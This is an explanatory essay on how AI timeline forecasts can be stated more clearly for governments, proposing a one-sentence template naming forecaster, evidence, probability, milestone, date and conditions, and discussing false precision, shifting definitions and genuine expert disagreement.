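No government seems to have adopted a standard vocabulary for AI timelines, and nobody seems to have proposed a complete one. The EU's Code of Practice comes closest, since it asks developers for time ranges or probability distributions. A reader commenting on AI Futures Project's January 2026 explanation of its forecasts suggested using the vocabulary of intelligence analysis. That would fix the meaning of "likely" but not of "AGI" or "soon". It could also discourage forecasters from using numerical probabilities. In 2015 the US Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts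 that it "does not condone the use of probability percentages" for likelihood.

Several less formal practices already exist.

| Form | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Futures Project's August 2026 forecasts | A defined milestone, a median with 10% and 90% dates, the forecaster, and no deliberate slowdown | How an outsider would check what a company "would rather" do |
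| A question on a forecasting site | The test for the event, and the probability of each date | Who the forecasters are and what evidence they used |
| Chances by presidential term | The time window and the probability | The event and the conditions, unless the speaker adds them |
| A plain description instead of "AGI" | Roughly what the AI can do | Everything else |
| The International AI Safety Report of January 2025 | How far experts disagree | How many experts hold each view, and what numbers they would give |

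The AI Futures Project's form is the most complete, but a standard also has to name the kind of date, because the project has published three kinds: most likely years, medians, and the date its model produces when every setting is at its median value. The third can be quite different from what a forecaster believes. In January 2026, Lifland's own median for the Automated Coder was about a year and a half later than the model's date because he thought the model was missing things.

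In conversation, people often don't say which kind of date they mean. The LessWrong post *What do you mean by a two year AGI timeline* considers several meanings. The average date, which many people would think of first, doesn't exist if there is any chance that AGI never arrives. The speaker might mean the average over the cases where it does arrive, or the median. If someone gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving in 2 years, a 40% chance of arriving in 20 years and a 20% chance of never arriving, the average over the first two cases is 11 years, but the median is 20.

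Forecasting sites are better at defining the event, because their rules have to be clear enough for someone to decide later who was right. One long-running Metaculus question is about when the first general AI will appear. Among other requirements, the system must pass as human in a two-hour conversation with suspicious judges and be able to assemble a model Ferrari from written instructions. The forecast date would mislead an official who cares about office jobs, because AI could transform those jobs years before a robot can assemble the model car.

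A plain description is easier to understand but harder to test. When Helen Toner testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2024, she described AGI as AI roughly as smart or capable as a person. That description doesn't settle the arguments over whether GPT-6 Astra counts as AGI.

The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chaired, had to represent the views of about 100 contributors fairly. Its January 2025 edition told governments that experts disagreed about whether AI's abilities would advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly in the coming months and years. This is honest about the disagreement, but a minister can't tell from it whether one expert in twenty or one in two expects extremely rapid progress.

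### A one-sentence template

The five parts of a forecast fit into one sentence, with separate blanks for the forecaster and the evidence:

> *Forecaster*, judging from *evidence*, gives a *probability* chance that *milestone* will have happened by *date*, assuming *conditions*.

The sentence should give a probability for a second date whenever possible, because a single probability doesn't show how the remaining probability is spread over time. The made-up forecaster from the first section could say, "Judging from past progress, I give a 30% chance that AI will be able to do all remote work by the end of 2029, and a 66% chance by the end of 2035, assuming nobody deliberately slows the research." This is about forty words, which is long for a speech but would fit easily in written testimony.

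The template is also useful for finding gaps in what other people have said. The first example is Kokotajlo's statement to the Senate in September 2026:

Daniel Kokotajlo gives about a 50% chance that AI will do the whole research process at the leading companies by the end of 2028. The basis for this figure and the conditions it assumes are not stated.

The second is Ursula von der Leyen's statement about AI in her May 2025 budget speech:

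The forecast that AI will approach human reasoning by the end of 2026 leaves out who made it, the evidence behind it, its probability, the test for whether AI has approached human reasoning, and the conditions it assumes.

The third is the Defense One headline of November 2026:

> [Experts not named], judging from [evidence not stated], give a [probability not stated] chance that superintelligent AI [definition not stated] will arrive between 2027 and [latest date not stated], assuming [conditions not stated].

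Kokotajlo's statement is the most useful of the three. A senator would only need to ask him what the 50% was based on, whether it assumed that nobody slowed AI down, and what would count as "the whole" research process. The other two statements leave out most of the details. That is a minor fault in a headline, which has only a few words to get people to read the article, but a budget speech has room to include a name and a number.

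An aide who fills in missing parts of a forecast from other sources should mark them as guesses. For example, Kokotajlo's team had assumed no slowdown in its August forecasts, so an aide might add that condition to his testimony. The aide would probably be right, but Kokotajlo didn't state the condition to the senators. Redwood Research did this well when it assumed that Anthropic's "we expect" meant about 50% and told readers that this was its own assumption.

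### False precision

The most common objection to numbers is that they imply more knowledge than anyone has. A 2007 US intelligence estimate avoided numbers on the grounds that they "would imply more rigor than we intend". Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence, asks how a 7-in-10 chance differs from a 6-in-10 chance, apart from the analyst's greater conviction.

The tournament data partly support Lowenthal. Friedman and colleagues calculated how many equal ranges the probability scale needed before rounding forecasts to those ranges stopped measurably reducing accuracy. The number was about six for the average question and about eleven for the average superforecaster, which is roughly one range for every ten percentage points. So very good forecasters can tell 60% from 70%, at least over a few months, but that is near the limit of most people's ability. Nobody has shown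 that anyone can make such fine distinctions about AI ten years ahead.

This is a reason to round the number, not to replace it with a word. Tournament forecasters chose multiples of five for about three-quarters of their forecasts. An AI forecast for 2035 could also be rounded to a multiple of five without losing much. Small probabilities need finer steps, because a 1% chance of catastrophe and a 5% chance call for very different budgets.

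*Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* (2023), an online essay, argues against even this much rounding. It points out that "10%" might mean exactly 10% or anything near it, and that adding "roughly" doesn't specify how rough the estimate is. It recommends giving the best estimate exactly and then stating its resilience, meaning how far it would be likely to move with more evidence or thought. An AI forecaster could do this by reporting past changes. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was November 2027, and it had moved by about two years since January. Readers who knew that would be more cautious about planning around the exact month.

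The essay is right about calculations, where rounding too early can distort the result. Suppose an outcome needs three steps, each with a 35% chance if the previous one happens. The chance of all three is 4.3% (0.35³), but rounding each step to 40% first gives 6.4%, which is about 50% higher. Forecasters should calculate with the exact figures and round only the answer they give to a minister.

### Journalists who drop the number

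Even when a forecaster follows the template, a newspaper can print "AI could end humanity by 2030". No standard can prevent this, because journalists don't have to follow it. The AI Futures Project had published its uncertainty in detail, but the newspaper reports of January 2026 were still muddled.

Forecasters can make such mistakes less likely. Putting the old and new medians in the same sentence, as in "my median for AGI has moved from 2028 to December 2030", helps reporters avoid confusing them. Forecasters can also put the probability in the most quotable sentence and leave out phrases such as "any year now", which a reporter with limited space is likely to quote instead. Even if every newspaper drops the number, officials can still find it in the original forecast.

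### Definitions that fail as the event approaches

A definition that seems exact ten years before an event can become useless as the event gets closer. Ord defended his own loose definition of transformative AI on these grounds when a reader asked for something measurable. He gave the example of AI that can replace 99% of fully remote jobs. The date AI reaches that threshold may depend on the last few jobs, which might stay with people because the law requires someone to take responsibility. Those jobs hardly matter to someone who wants to know when AI will be dangerous, so that person would need a second forecast to connect the two dates.

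Ord's point is good, but a vague milestone has the same problem, only less visibly. Two forecasters who both predict "AI that could take over the world" may have different systems in mind, and nobody could check which of them was right. A forecaster can instead use the measurable milestone and explain in a sentence how it relates to the event that matters.

Another solution is to use a series of milestones. *Clarifying and predicting AGI* suggests treating AGI as a matter of degree as it gets closer. It calls a system a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts at most mental tasks when the experts have time *t* for each task. A one-second AGI would have to beat them at tasks like recognising objects in a picture, and a one-minute AGI at tasks like answering questions about a short text. Forecasters could give separate dates for one-day, one-month and one-year AGI. People would still argue over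 what "most tasks" means, but an argument about the one-day level wouldn't make the one-year forecast useless.

Forecasters shouldn't redefine a milestone when AI is close to reaching it, because then nobody can tell whether the forecast was wrong or the definition changed. They can add a better milestone and keep scoring forecasts against the old one.

### Speakers who prefer to be vague

Some speakers leave out numbers because vagueness helps them. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser describe how analysts can avoid criticism by reinterpreting a vague judgement after the event, which is known as "elastic redefinition". Someone who says that AGI is coming "soon" can keep reinterpreting the word for decades. A company may also want investors to hear a bold forecast and regulators to hear a cautious one, and "could arrive in the next few years" can be read either way.

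Such speakers won't adopt a standard voluntarily, so the people who receive the forecasts have to ask for it. A Senate committee could send the template to witnesses with their invitations. The EU's AI Office could ask developers to put a probability on every range they submit under the Code. A witness could still refuse to give a number, sometimes reasonably, but the omission would be visible to everyone.

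A speaker can still put a dishonest number in the template. But if a chief executive tells a committee that there is an 80% chance of AGI by the end of 2028, gives similar forecasts for several other milestones, and none of them arrive on time, the committee will have good reason to trust that executive less. The committee couldn't draw that conclusion if the executive had only said "soon" each time.

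### Real disagreement

Better wording won't settle the main argument about when advanced AI will arrive. In the 2023 LessWrong discussion *AI Timelines*, Daniel Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil disagreed about when it would be possible to automate 99% of the jobs that were fully remote at the time, although they were answering the same question and each had spent at least hundreds of hours on the subject.

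| Forecaster | Median | Approximate year |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 4 years | 2027 |
| Cotra | 13 years | 2036 |
| Erdil | 40 years | 2063 |

The forecasters' medians were 36 years apart, and wording can explain little of that gap. They disagreed about questions such as how quickly AI would improve and what would hold it back. A government that standardised every word in their forecasts would still have had to decide what to do about the disagreement.

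But wording can matter just as much. In the AI Impacts survey of the same year, answers to the questions about tasks and occupations differed by 69 years, and much of that gap may have come from how the questions were asked.

Without a common form, an official can't tell whether two forecasters disagree about when AGI will arrive or just mean different things by "AGI". An aide can clear up a difference in definitions with a phone call. If the forecasters mean the same thing and still differ by 36 years, the official needs to ask what evidence would change their minds, and to choose policies that would make sense in both 2027 and 2063.
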